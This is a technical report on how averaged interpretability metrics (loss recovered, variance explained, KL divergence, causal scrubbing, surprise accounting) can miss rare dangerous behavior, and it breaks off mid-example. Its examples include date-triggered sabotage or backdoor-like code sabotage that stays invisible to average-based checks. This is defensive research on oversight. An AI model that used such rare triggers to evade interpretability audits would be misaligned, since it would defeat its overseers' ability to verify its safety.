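# Average-case completeness metrics and rare dangerous behavior in the unexplained residual

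## What completeness metrics measure

A completeness metric measures how much of a neural network's behavior or internal activity an explanation accounts for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow, and they use these metrics to compare explanations and judge how complete each one is. A typical result is that an explanation recovers 98% of a model's performance. The residual is whatever the explanation doesn't account for.

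Nearly all common completeness metrics are averages over a sample of inputs. Averaging does little harm when the aim is to compare two methods, but it may do more when someone bases a safety claim on the explanation, such as the claim that a model never sabotages the code it writes. Sabotage on one input in a million would make that claim false but hardly change the average. Rare decisive behavior is behavior that is very infrequent on the averaged inputs but determines whether a safety claim is true. Could the residual of an explanation with an excellent score contain such behavior? If so, how small must the residual be before a given safety claim follows, and would some other measurement work better than an average?

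### Activations, features, circuits and ablation

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. Between input and output, each layer turns one list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The activations at one place in the network, on one token, form a vector $x$. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, the layers add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. This report uses "residual" on its own for something different, which is whatever an explanation of the model misses.

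Single entries of $x$ seldom have tidy meanings, because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, directions in activation space that they take to stand for one concept each. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the decomposition they are after as

$$x \approx x_0 + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

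where $x_0$ is a fixed offset, the $d_i$ are feature directions of length one, far more numerous than the dimensions of $x$, and the coefficients $f_i(x)$ are zero for most features on any given input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a decomposition. Its encoder turns $x$ into the coefficients, and its decoder adds up the directions in those proportions to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training pushes down the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ together with a penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and simply keeps the $k$ largest coefficients.

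Another kind of explanation is a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out some task. The most studied circuit is a set of attention heads (components that move information between token positions) in GPT-2 that Kevin Wang and colleagues picked out by hand. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the circuit is supposed to produce "Mary".

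Researchers test an explanation by ablation, which means overwriting some activations while the model runs to delete the information they carry. Zero ablation sets the activations to zero, mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset, and resample ablation sets them to the values they took on another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the dataset. Information that stays constant, such as the fact that the sentence is in English or that a name comes next, is kept. To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still does the task. To test an SAE, they replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ and run the rest of the model.

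### Three formulas

The first usual metric is loss recovered. A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Averaging over a body of text gives three numbers: the loss of the intact model, the loss with the explanation standing in for the part explained, and a baseline loss with that part knocked out. Then

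$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{explanation}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Suppose the baseline loss is 8 nats, the model's is 3 and the explanation's is 3.1. The explanation closes 4.9 of the 5 nats between baseline and model, so it recovers 98%. An explanation with the same loss as the baseline scores zero. The formula doesn't limit scores to between 0 and 100%, and values outside that range do occur. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, uses this metric with zero ablation as the baseline, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did earlier. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores of roughly 92% to 97% for SAEs on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B.

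The second metric, the fraction of variance explained, ignores the model's output and looks only at how well the SAE rebuilds the activations:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs. The denominator is the total variance, so an explanation that always guessed the mean would score zero. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the change in language-model loss as its main measure and variance explained as a secondary check.

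The third is the mean KL divergence. Write $P(y \mid s)$ for the probability that the intact model gives to next token $y$ after text $s$, and $Q(y \mid s)$ for the probability with the explanation in place. Then

$$\text{mean KL} = \mathbb{E}_s \sum_y P(y \mid s)\, \ln \frac{P(y \mid s)}{Q(y \mid s)}$$

The metric is zero when the two distributions agree on every text in the sample, and positive otherwise. Researchers use it for both circuits and SAEs.

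KL divergence and loss can give different results because KL compares the explanation with the model, while loss compares each of them with the text. Suppose two inputs are equally common and each has only two candidate tokens. The model gives the correct token a probability of 50% on both inputs. With the explanation in place, the correct token gets 80% on one input and 31.25% on the other. The average loss is the same, about 0.69 nats, so loss recovered is 100%, but the predictions differ on both inputs and the mean KL divergence is about 0.15 nats.

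All three metrics also leave out the size of the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width, with a single active feature per input, could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly and teach nobody anything. They regard the trade-off between fidelity and sparsity as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE. (The Alignment Research Center's surprise accounting puts a price on the explanation's length as well.)

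### What the baseline does to the score

A worse baseline raises the score of the same explanation. The earlier explanation has a loss of 3.1 nats, against the model's 3. It scores 98% when the baseline loss is 8 nats but only 90% when the baseline loss is 4, though it misses 0.1 nats in both cases.

Zero ablation is a very bad baseline because wiping out the residual stream wrecks the model, which makes any reconstruction look good by comparison. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, for which they trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. By the zero-ablation measure, the SAE looked nearly complete, recovering 98.2% of the loss. They prefer to measure how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. By that measure, GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in was only as good as a model trained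 with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Variance explained has a similar weakness, which sits in the denominator. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, traced it to a handful of enormous activation values that language models produce at a few token positions. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B these values put about 99.9% of all the variance along one direction. The unexplained fraction splits accordingly:

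$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1 U_1 + (1-w_1)\, U_{\text{rest}}$$

where $w_1$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance, and $U_1$ and $U_{\text{rest}}$ are the fractions left unexplained along that direction and outside it. An SAE rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $U_1$ is close to zero and the reported error is the error everywhere else multiplied by the tiny number $1-w_1$. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance and left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, an understatement of about 890 times. This is an extreme case. In Gemma Scope 2, a released set of SAEs, the factor was about 2.1, and normalizing the activations shrinks the effect substantially in some other released SAEs.

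For circuits, the ablation method plays much the same role as the baseline. Miller and colleagues retested the GPT-2 circuit for choosing between names such as "Mary" and "John". Its discoverers had measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong names, and found that the circuit kept 87% of it. That percentage fell when Miller and colleagues used resample ablation instead of mean ablation. It rose when they ablated individual connections instead of whole components, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Averaging the percentages for single prompts also gave a much higher figure than dividing the circuit's average gap by the full model's average gap.

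Miller and colleagues think this problem is more than sloppiness that a standard protocol would fix, and one of their toy cases supports them. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew how it worked. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but can omit it under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. Neither circuit is wrong, because the choice of ablation determines whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

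### What the evaluation distribution does to the score

A metric averages over a distribution of inputs, called the evaluation distribution. The GPT-2 circuit scored consistently higher on prompts with the names in one order than in the other, so the mix of prompts affects the average score. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

Small choices about the data can change what variance explained measures. In Llama-3.1-8B, the enormous activations occur mainly on the first token of each text. Delisle and Tan found that excluding that position cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. Variance explained is therefore mostly a test of that one direction unless the first token is excluded, in which case it tests nearly everything else. Excluding the first token barely helped in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the dominant direction's share stayed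 at 99.7%.

### Causal scrubbing and the case for expected loss

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) is the most systematic attempt to score a whole explanation with a single number. A hypothesis is a simplified diagram of the computation plus a map from its nodes to parts of the model. The algorithm works backwards from the output, replacing each activation with its value on a different, randomly chosen input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true. For example, if a component only checks whether the first number in the input exceeds 3, its activation on an input that begins with 5 should be interchangeable with its activation on one that begins with 8. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get their values from any input. The algorithm makes all these swaps together, and the loss should hardly change if the hypothesis is right. The score is loss recovered,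 with the loss under randomly shuffled labels as the baseline.

On a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, two partial versions of the team's hypothesis scored 88% and 84%. The full version, which is more specific and so permits more swaps, scored 72%. On induction (continuing a phrase as it continued earlier in the text), a first hypothesis recovered 35% and a revised one 86%, both measured on web text that the team had filtered for places where induction is likely to help.

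The team compares expected losses rather than the outputs themselves because noise may partly drive a model's outputs, and an explanation that had to match the full distribution of outputs would also have to explain where the noise comes from. For example, a network with random, untrained weights does nothing interesting, but its outputs still vary with the input in great detail. One line is enough to explain its loss, since the outputs have nothing to do with the labels, but an explanation of its outputs would have to reproduce all of that detail.

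This is a good argument if the aim is to explain why a model performs well. But an explanation can reach the right loss by computing a different function from the model's. Requiring outputs to match would rule out many such cases, but not all. For example, a model could compute $\sin x$ from three components, two that each contribute $\sin x$ and one that contributes $-\sin x$. An explanation that names only one of the positive components matches the output exactly but misses two thirds of the mechanism. Redwood Research concedes that causal scrubbing can pass hypotheses that are importantly false or incomplete. A co-author wrote "I don't really know what those numbers mean" about the percentages in a comment some months later.

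### The residual in activations, in outputs and in loss

"The residual" can refer to three quantities, and a small value for one does not guarantee a small value for the others. The residual in activations is the vector $x-\hat{x}$ on a given input. The residual in outputs is the difference between $P$ and $Q$ on that input, which KL divergence measures. The residual in loss is $L_{\text{explanation}} - L_{\text{model}}$, which is 0.1 nats in the worked example.

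If the activations match exactly on an input, so do the outputs, and if the outputs match on every input, so does the loss. But matching loss doesn't guarantee matching outputs, and matching outputs don't guarantee matching activations. The effect of an activation residual depends on whether later layers use the directions it lies along, so a large residual can be harmless and a small one damaging. Gao and colleagues found that squared error and KL divergence followed a clean power law as their SAEs grew at a fixed sparsity, which makes squared error a fair proxy for KL divergence within one family of SAEs. But the relation broke when they changed the number of active features after training, and TopK SAEs affected the model's loss less than other designs with the same squared error.

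Converting outputs to loss also discards information. The residual in loss can be positive on one token and negative on the next, so errors cancel in the average, as they did with the 80% and the 31.25%. Loss also depends only on the probability of the token that came next in the text. Suppose that at some position the model gives a dangerous continuation a probability of one in a thousand, while the explanation gives it zero and spreads that probability over other wrong tokens. The loss at that position is exactly the same. The KL divergence there does reflect the difference, but it is still one term in an average over the whole evaluation distribution.

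## How an average weights behavior by its frequency

An average multiplies each error by how often the error occurs. Suppose a model does something unusual on a fraction $p$ of the tokens in the evaluation distribution, and on those tokens the explanation's loss exceeds the model's by $\Delta$ nats. On all other tokens the explanation is off by $\varepsilon$ nats on average. The residual in loss is then

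$$L_{\text{explanation}} - L_{\text{model}} = (1-p)\,\varepsilon + p\,\Delta$$

and the unusual behavior contributes $p\Delta$ of it.

Suppose $p = 10^{-6}$ and $\Delta = 10$. A difference of 10 nats on one token means that the explanation gives the token that came next about 22,000 times less probability than the model does, but the mean loss rises by only $10^{-5}$ nats. If the baseline loss is 5 nats above the model's and the explanation is perfect everywhere else, loss recovered is 99.9998%. At this frequency, $\Delta$ would have to reach 5,000 nats to lower the score by 0.1 percentage points.

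Common tokens carry far more weight. If commas make up 3% of a text, predicting each comma 0.001 nats better lowers the mean loss by $3 \times 10^{-5}$ nats. That is three times the gain from getting the unusual behavior right, so an explanation that misses the behavior but predicts commas slightly better gets the higher score.

The frequency in the formula is per token, which can make it much lower than the frequency per task. Suppose a model sabotages one coding task in a million, and the sabotage takes up ten tokens of a thousand-token answer. Then $p$ is $10^{-8}$, and the mean loss rises by $10^{-7}$ nats. The frequency also depends on the evaluation distribution. If a model misbehaves only when the date is later than any date in the evaluation text, $p$ is zero on that text, and the behavior doesn't affect the score even if it becomes common later.

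When the metric is based on loss, $\Delta$ can even be negative. Suppose the evaluation text contains correct code at a point where the model would insert a flaw. The model gives the correct token a probability of one in 10,000, and an explanation that omits the sabotage gives it nearly 100%. The explanation's loss on that token is about 9.2 nats lower than the model's, so missing the sabotage slightly raises loss recovered. Mean KL divergence avoids this problem, but it is still an average.

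### Rare features and the variance

The same weighting applies to activations. Suppose a feature fires with probability $p$, always at strength $a$, and is otherwise zero. Its mean is $pa$ and its mean square is $pa^2$, so its variance is

$$p a^2 - (pa)^2 = p(1-p)\,a^2$$

These contributions add up to the total variance if the features fire independently or their directions are perpendicular. An explanation that omits one feature but is otherwise correct leaves that feature's share of the variance unexplained. At equal strength, a feature that fires on one token in ten contributes 90,000 times as much variance as one that fires on one token in a million. The rare feature would have to be 300 times stronger to contribute as much.

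*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark of artificial activations along these lines, with 16,384 known features. The most frequent feature fires on 40% of samples at a strength of about 5, and the rarest on 0.05% at a strength of about 4. By the formula, the most frequent feature contributes roughly 750 times as much variance as the rarest.

Because the benchmark's true features are known, it also shows that a higher fraction of variance explained often doesn't mean an SAE has found more of them. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, matched the true features best but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time, improved their reconstructions by exploiting the overlap between feature directions, without learning the true features. Frequency isn't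 the only cause of this mismatch, but the mismatch makes variance explained a weak guide to which features are missing.

### How much data it takes to notice

A large enough sample can, in principle, detect a very small shift in the mean. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation, across tokens, of the difference between the explanation's loss and the model's. The mean of that difference over $n$ tokens has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For a shift of $p\Delta$ to stand out at three standard errors, the sample needs about

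$$n = \left(\frac{3\sigma}{p\,\Delta}\right)^2$$

tokens. The table uses $\Delta = 10$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and a 5-nat gap to the baseline, and assumes no other errors when it gives loss recovered.

| Frequency per token | Rise in mean loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-4}$ | 99.998% | $9 \times 10^{6}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 99.9998% | $9 \times 10^{8}$ |
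| $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 99.99998% | $9 \times 10^{10}$ |
| $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-7}$ | 99.999998% | $9 \times 10^{12}$ |

Each tenfold drop in frequency multiplies the required sample by a hundred. The assumed $\sigma$ is probably too low for an explanation that is off by 0.1 nats on average. If $\sigma$ were 1, every number in the last column would be a hundred times larger.

Even 900 million tokens would only establish that the mean residual is, say, 0.10001 nats and not 0.1. To link the extra 0.00001 to a particular behavior, an evaluator would need a second explanation that differs only in including that behavior. Yet the same sample would contain about 900 tokens on which the explanation is off by 10 nats, a hundred times the standard deviation. Each would stand out in a list of single-token errors, but averaging discards the individual errors. A random sample of a million tokens has a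 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million behavior entirely, so a test of that size that finds no failures does not rule the behavior out.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A behavior can be rare because the inputs that trigger it are rare, as in the cases so far, or because the model seldom samples it, even though it could follow any prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues argue in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that current safety evaluations concentrate on which inputs lead to harmful outputs and neglect the small chance of a harmful output on a given input. They point out that people query language models billions of times a day. If every prompt had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, a billion queries would produce about a thousand of them.

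Suppose the explanation gives that reply a probability of $10^{-9}$ where the model gives it $10^{-6}$, and otherwise matches the model's proportions. Treating the harmful reply as one outcome and all other replies as the second, the KL divergence on any prompt is

$$10^{-6} \ln \frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-9}} + (1-10^{-6}) \ln \frac{1-10^{-6}}{1-10^{-9}} \approx 5.9 \times 10^{-6} \text{ nats}$$

The first term is about $6.9 \times 10^{-6}$ and the second about $-1.0 \times 10^{-6}$, so the divergence is about $5.9 \times 10^{-6}$ nats. This is smaller than the $10^{-5}$ nats from the rare-input example, even though the explanation understates the risk a thousandfold. Making the explanation worse adds little to the divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If the explanation gave a probability of $10^{-12}$, understating the risk a millionfold, the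 divergence would be only about $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ nats.

Rare inputs and rare outputs call for different remedies. With a rare input, the error is large in one place, so a search for the worst input could find it. That search doesn't help with a rare output, because the divergence is equally tiny on every prompt. If the rare output is a single token, though, an evaluator who knows which token to look for doesn't have to wait for it to occur. They can read the model's probability for that token on any prompt and compare it with the explanation's probability. Longer replies can be worded in too many ways to check them all.

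### Concept frequency and dictionary size

Frequency also affects which features an SAE learns, since its training minimizes an average squared error. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) gave evidence of this in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

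Researchers studied what determines whether a concept gets a feature, using 100 to 200 single-word concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They gave the model a prompt ending in each concept and identified the five features that fired most strongly. A person then judged whether an automatically written description of any of those features picked out the concept. The researchers compared the results with how often each word occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data.

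Frequent concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live features, those that fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest SAE had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was somewhat below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues concluded that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features to have its own feature. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the training data would also have to grow in proportion to the concept's rarity.

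By this rule, the largest dictionary would probably contain a one-in-a-million concept, and the smallest would have about an even chance of containing it. But its presence would hardly affect the score. The test for live features would also nearly always class much rarer features as dead. A feature that correctly fires once in a billion tokens, for example, has only about a 1% chance of firing in a sample of ten million.

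The evidence has limits. Counting words is crude (a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal), and the SAEs' training data resembled the model's own, so it's unclear whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' data or in the model's data matters. The reconstruction can also contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. In the paper's example, the features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together specify New York City. Sabotage might likewise be a rare combination of common features. The reconstruction could then preserve it even though someone reading through the dictionary would find no entry for it.

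Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a simple model of why frequency would decide what gets a feature. They assume that different features occupy perpendicular directions and that each dictionary entry serves only one feature. The expected training loss is then

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$, $n_i$ is the number of dictionary entries the SAE devotes to it and $L_i$ is the loss that remains when the feature occurs. In the simplest case a feature is either absent or present at strength 1. It costs 1 if it has no entry, and a small sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. Adding an entry for feature $i$ thus lowers the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, and the best dictionary with $N$ entries covers the $N$ most frequent features. If frequencies fall off as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$,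 the part of the loss that a larger dictionary can still remove shrinks as $N^{-\alpha}$. The training loss therefore improves smoothly with size while the rarest features remain uncovered.

Some features may not be single directions. A position on a circle, for example, takes two dimensions, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by adding entries that each cover a narrower arc. If such a feature is common, it could take up entries that would otherwise go to rare features. If the loss on a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ with the number of entries $n$, and $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the share of entries that go to new features tends to zero as the dictionary grows. In one simulation with a single common feature of this type, a dictionary of 100 million entries covered only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs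 on artificial shapes whose points also varied in distance from the center, the loss stopped improving early, which would leave entries for rare features.

Later work has built on the frequency ordering or tried to correct it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains SAEs with 4,096 entries on the 16,384 artificial features of SynthSAEBench, and assumes that each SAE learns roughly the first 4,096 features and leaves the other 12,288 outside its dictionary.

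Even a wide enough dictionary may learn rare features slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average training update for an isolated feature is proportional to how often the feature fires. In its analysis of ordinary gradient descent, the ratio between the slowest and fastest learning times in the dictionary is at least the ratio between the highest and lowest firing frequencies. If the most frequent feature fires on one token in ten and the rarest on one in a million, that ratio of frequencies is 100,000. Adam, the optimizer used to train many SAEs, reduces the disparity but doesn't remove it. The paper proposes rescaling each update by its effect on the probabilities the SAE assigns, which cancels the frequency factor completely under certain conditions.

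Their method, BeFOND, detected the rarest quarter of features on SynthSAEBench better than every SAE they compared it with. This is encouraging, but the rarest features there fire about once in 2,000 samples, 500 times more often than a one-in-a-million feature. The theorem also concerns how fast the dictionary approaches the minimum of an averaged objective, and that minimum is the same with or without the correction. Faster learning therefore wouldn't by itself stop a dictionary with too few entries from favoring common features. (Another approach is to change the training data, as Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, did by fine-tuning specialized SAEs on text from one subject area.)

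### Variance and computational importance

The value of $p(1-p)a^2$ depends on a feature's strength as well as its frequency, and a model can depend heavily on a feature that it represents weakly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this by training small networks to output two independent facts about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy fact was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Both were true in half of the examples, and the networks learned to output both perfectly on unseen examples.

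The two features had the same role in the layer just before the output, where one final linear step turned each of them into an answer. But a follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only around 5%. An explanation that rebuilt everything except the hard feature would therefore explain about 95% of the variance and leave the network guessing on one of its two tasks. Measuring the loss would expose this failure immediately, since the hard question comes up on every example. If the missing feature were both weak and rare, neither the loss nor the variance explained would reveal much.

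Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the network used the weak signal to answer the hard question. Pushing the activations along the hard feature's direction changed the network's answer to the hard question without changing its answer to the easy one. This took a smaller push than changing the easy answer did. When they kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but was at chance on the hard one, and it stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions.

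Another of their experiments varied how often features occurred. Features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the networks computed all of them perfectly. The researchers suggest that frequent features are learned earlier because they receive more training updates. But part of the gap comes from the variance of a binary feature, $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%. Equally strong features would therefore differ by a factor of 2.8 even without this effect.

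Learning order only partly explains why a harder feature takes up less variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap vanished when the analysis also counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs, which suggests that the network had spread the hard computation over several intermediate signals. The bias toward easier features isn't universal. Combining the Adam optimizer with moderate dropout, which randomly disables units during training, slightly reversed it, and some image networks represented shape more strongly than color, although color was easier to learn.

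Lampinen and colleagues ran these experiments on small networks with controlled tasks and didn't train SAEs on those networks. They argue that an SAE's squared-error objective favors high-variance features and so may neglect others that matter to the computation. Giving every direction equal weight wouldn't solve this. In the two-task network, all but two dimensions of the final layer must be irrelevant to the output, so most of the low-variance remainder is noise. Interventions on the network can separate the useful directions from the noise, but Lampinen and colleagues warn that researchers usually choose which directions to intervene on with methods that already favor high variance. Confirming that one feature matters also doesn't rule out that others do.

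## Description length, surprise accounting and rare cases

Averaging makes a rare error small by dividing it by the number of tokens. Counting total bits seems to avoid this problem because it doesn't involve that division.

### What a rare mechanism costs to describe

Suppose someone wants to send a complete record of a model's outputs on $N$ tokens in as few bits as possible. They first send an explanation of the model, then the corrections the receiver needs to recover the exact outputs. If the explanation gives an output probability $q$, specifying that output takes $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so better predictions mean shorter corrections. Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one that requires the fewest total bits for the explanation and corrections.

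Adding a rare mechanism to the explanation costs $K$ bits. If the mechanism acts on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and including it improves the predictions there by $\Delta$ nats per token, the corrections shrink by $Np\Delta/\ln 2$ bits. (Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts nats to bits.) The addition is worthwhile when

$$K < \frac{N p\,\Delta}{\ln 2}$$

For the one-in-a-million behavior with $\Delta = 10$, the saving is about 14 bits on a million tokens and about 14,400 bits on a billion. Fourteen bits can distinguish about 16,000 possibilities, too few to describe most mechanisms. But 14,400 bits is 1,800 characters of plain text, or roughly a page.

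The product $Np$ is the expected number of times the mechanism acts in the record. A mechanism that takes 1,000 bits to describe saves that many bits after about 70 occurrences, however many ordinary tokens lie between them. Common behavior doesn't displace it either, because each mechanism only has to save more bits than its own description takes. In an SAE with a fixed number of entries, by contrast, common features can take the places of rare ones.

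$K$ may be small, because it is the length of the addition given everything already in the explanation. If the explanation already covers how the model reads dates and how it writes insecure code, a short addition is enough to specify that a certain date triggers the insecure code.

Description length therefore accounts for rare behavior better than an average does, but it still depends on which tokens were recorded. Describing a mechanism that never acts on the recorded tokens adds $K$ bits and saves none, so the shortest description leaves it out. A behavior that occurs once in a trillion tokens has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a billion-token record.

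### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, has proposed a way of counting bits that also takes the network's structure into account. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* asks how surprising a fact about a network remains once someone has the explanation:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

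The surprise of the explanation counts the coincidences it relies on, such as a weight that happens to have the right sign. The surprise of the fact given the explanation is $\log_2(1/P)$, where $P$ is the probability the explanation assigns to the fact.

These explanations are heuristic, meaning they assume a lack of structure until someone points some out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, but one in ten is the natural estimate for digits with no known pattern. Unlike the conclusion of a proof, such an estimate can change when someone finds more structure. ARC prefers this approach because a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, and ARC considers proofs unworkable for large networks in the long term.

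The post's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. The shortest description of those outputs is "always TRUE", but that doesn't explain why this circuit produces them. Surprise accounting requires an explanation that derives the outputs from the gates.

The eight inputs feed two halves of the circuit, each a tree of seven gates, and a final gate joins the halves. Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible outputs carries one bit of surprise, the same as a fair coin landing heads, for a total of 256 bits.

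The first explanation is that the final gate is an OR. Stating this takes one bit, because the gate could equally have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE output now carries only $\log_2(1/0.75)$ bits of surprise.

A better explanation also uses the NOT gates. Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, which makes 15 pairs if the two inputs to the final gate count as a pair. Exactly one member of each of the eight pairs nearest the circuit's inputs has a NOT, while in each of the other seven pairs either both members have one or neither does. The two halves therefore start with opposite values. If the AND and OR gates were random, the correlation between the halves would weaken from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. The final gate would then output TRUE with probability $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.125 = 0.78125$.

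The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Negating an AND gives the OR of the negated inputs (one of De Morgan's laws), so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
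| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves only slightly more than 15, although the complete explanation depends on it. A search that added one pattern at a time and kept only clear improvements could miss the 23-bit explanation.

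The totals also depend on what counts as random. The OR gate adds one bit only if ANDs and ORs are assumed to have been equally likely. Jacob Hilton, who wrote the post, has acknowledged that this choice is somewhat arbitrary and makes the method harder to formalize.

### From 99% of inputs to all of them

A language model has too many possible inputs to check them all, as one can with this circuit's 256. A reader of the post asked Hilton what fact an evaluator would try to explain if they didn't know whether a model ever misbehaves. Hilton replied that the evaluator could start from a weaker claim that sampling supports, such as "the model does this less than once in a million times". They would look for the best explanation of that claim and use it to estimate how likely the bad behavior is. In the circuit, he said, the 23-bit explanation is probably still the best one for "TRUE on at least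 99% of inputs", and it shows that the output is TRUE on all of them.

The arithmetic supports him. At least 99% of 256 inputs means at least 254. With no explanation, that many TRUE outputs would carry about 241 bits of surprise. The explanations based on the final OR, with or without the pattern of NOT gates, total about 95 or 96 bits. The complete explanation still totals 23 bits, so it remains the shortest even when the claim is weakened.

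The amount of evidence still matters. Suppose the evaluator has checked only $n$ different inputs, all with the output TRUE, and wants to explain just those outputs. The one-bit explanation then totals about $1 + 0.415\,n$ bits, which is below 23 until $n$ reaches 54. With fewer than 54 checks, the explanation with the lowest total predicts FALSE on a quarter of the remaining inputs.

The 23-bit explanation extends to unchecked inputs because it describes relations between gates that hold whatever the input. ARC requires a structural reason of this kind before an estimator generalizes to inputs it hasn't checked. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers a network for which a crude structural argument predicts an average output of zero. An estimator runs the network on a hundred of its $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. Random sampling would suggest an average of 1, but ARC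 wants the estimator to return $100/2^n$, because the estimator has found no structural reason for the other inputs to behave like those hundred. In a 2026 post, Michael Winer of ARC likewise says that an estimator should never assume that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior, in the whole model or in any part of it.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) applies this reasoning to language models. If researchers understood mechanistically why a model's predictions are good in training, they could work out when those predictions would get worse under new conditions. For example, a model might give truthful answers only in situations that resemble training.

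### When a planted exception breaks the explanation

Planting an exception in the circuit tests whether the explanation of the common case also covers the rare one. Suppose someone adds a branch that uses seven OR gates to combine all eight input bits, some of them negated. The branch outputs FALSE on exactly one of the 256 possible inputs. A new final AND gate combines the branch with the old output, so the whole circuit is now TRUE on 255 inputs, or 99.6%.

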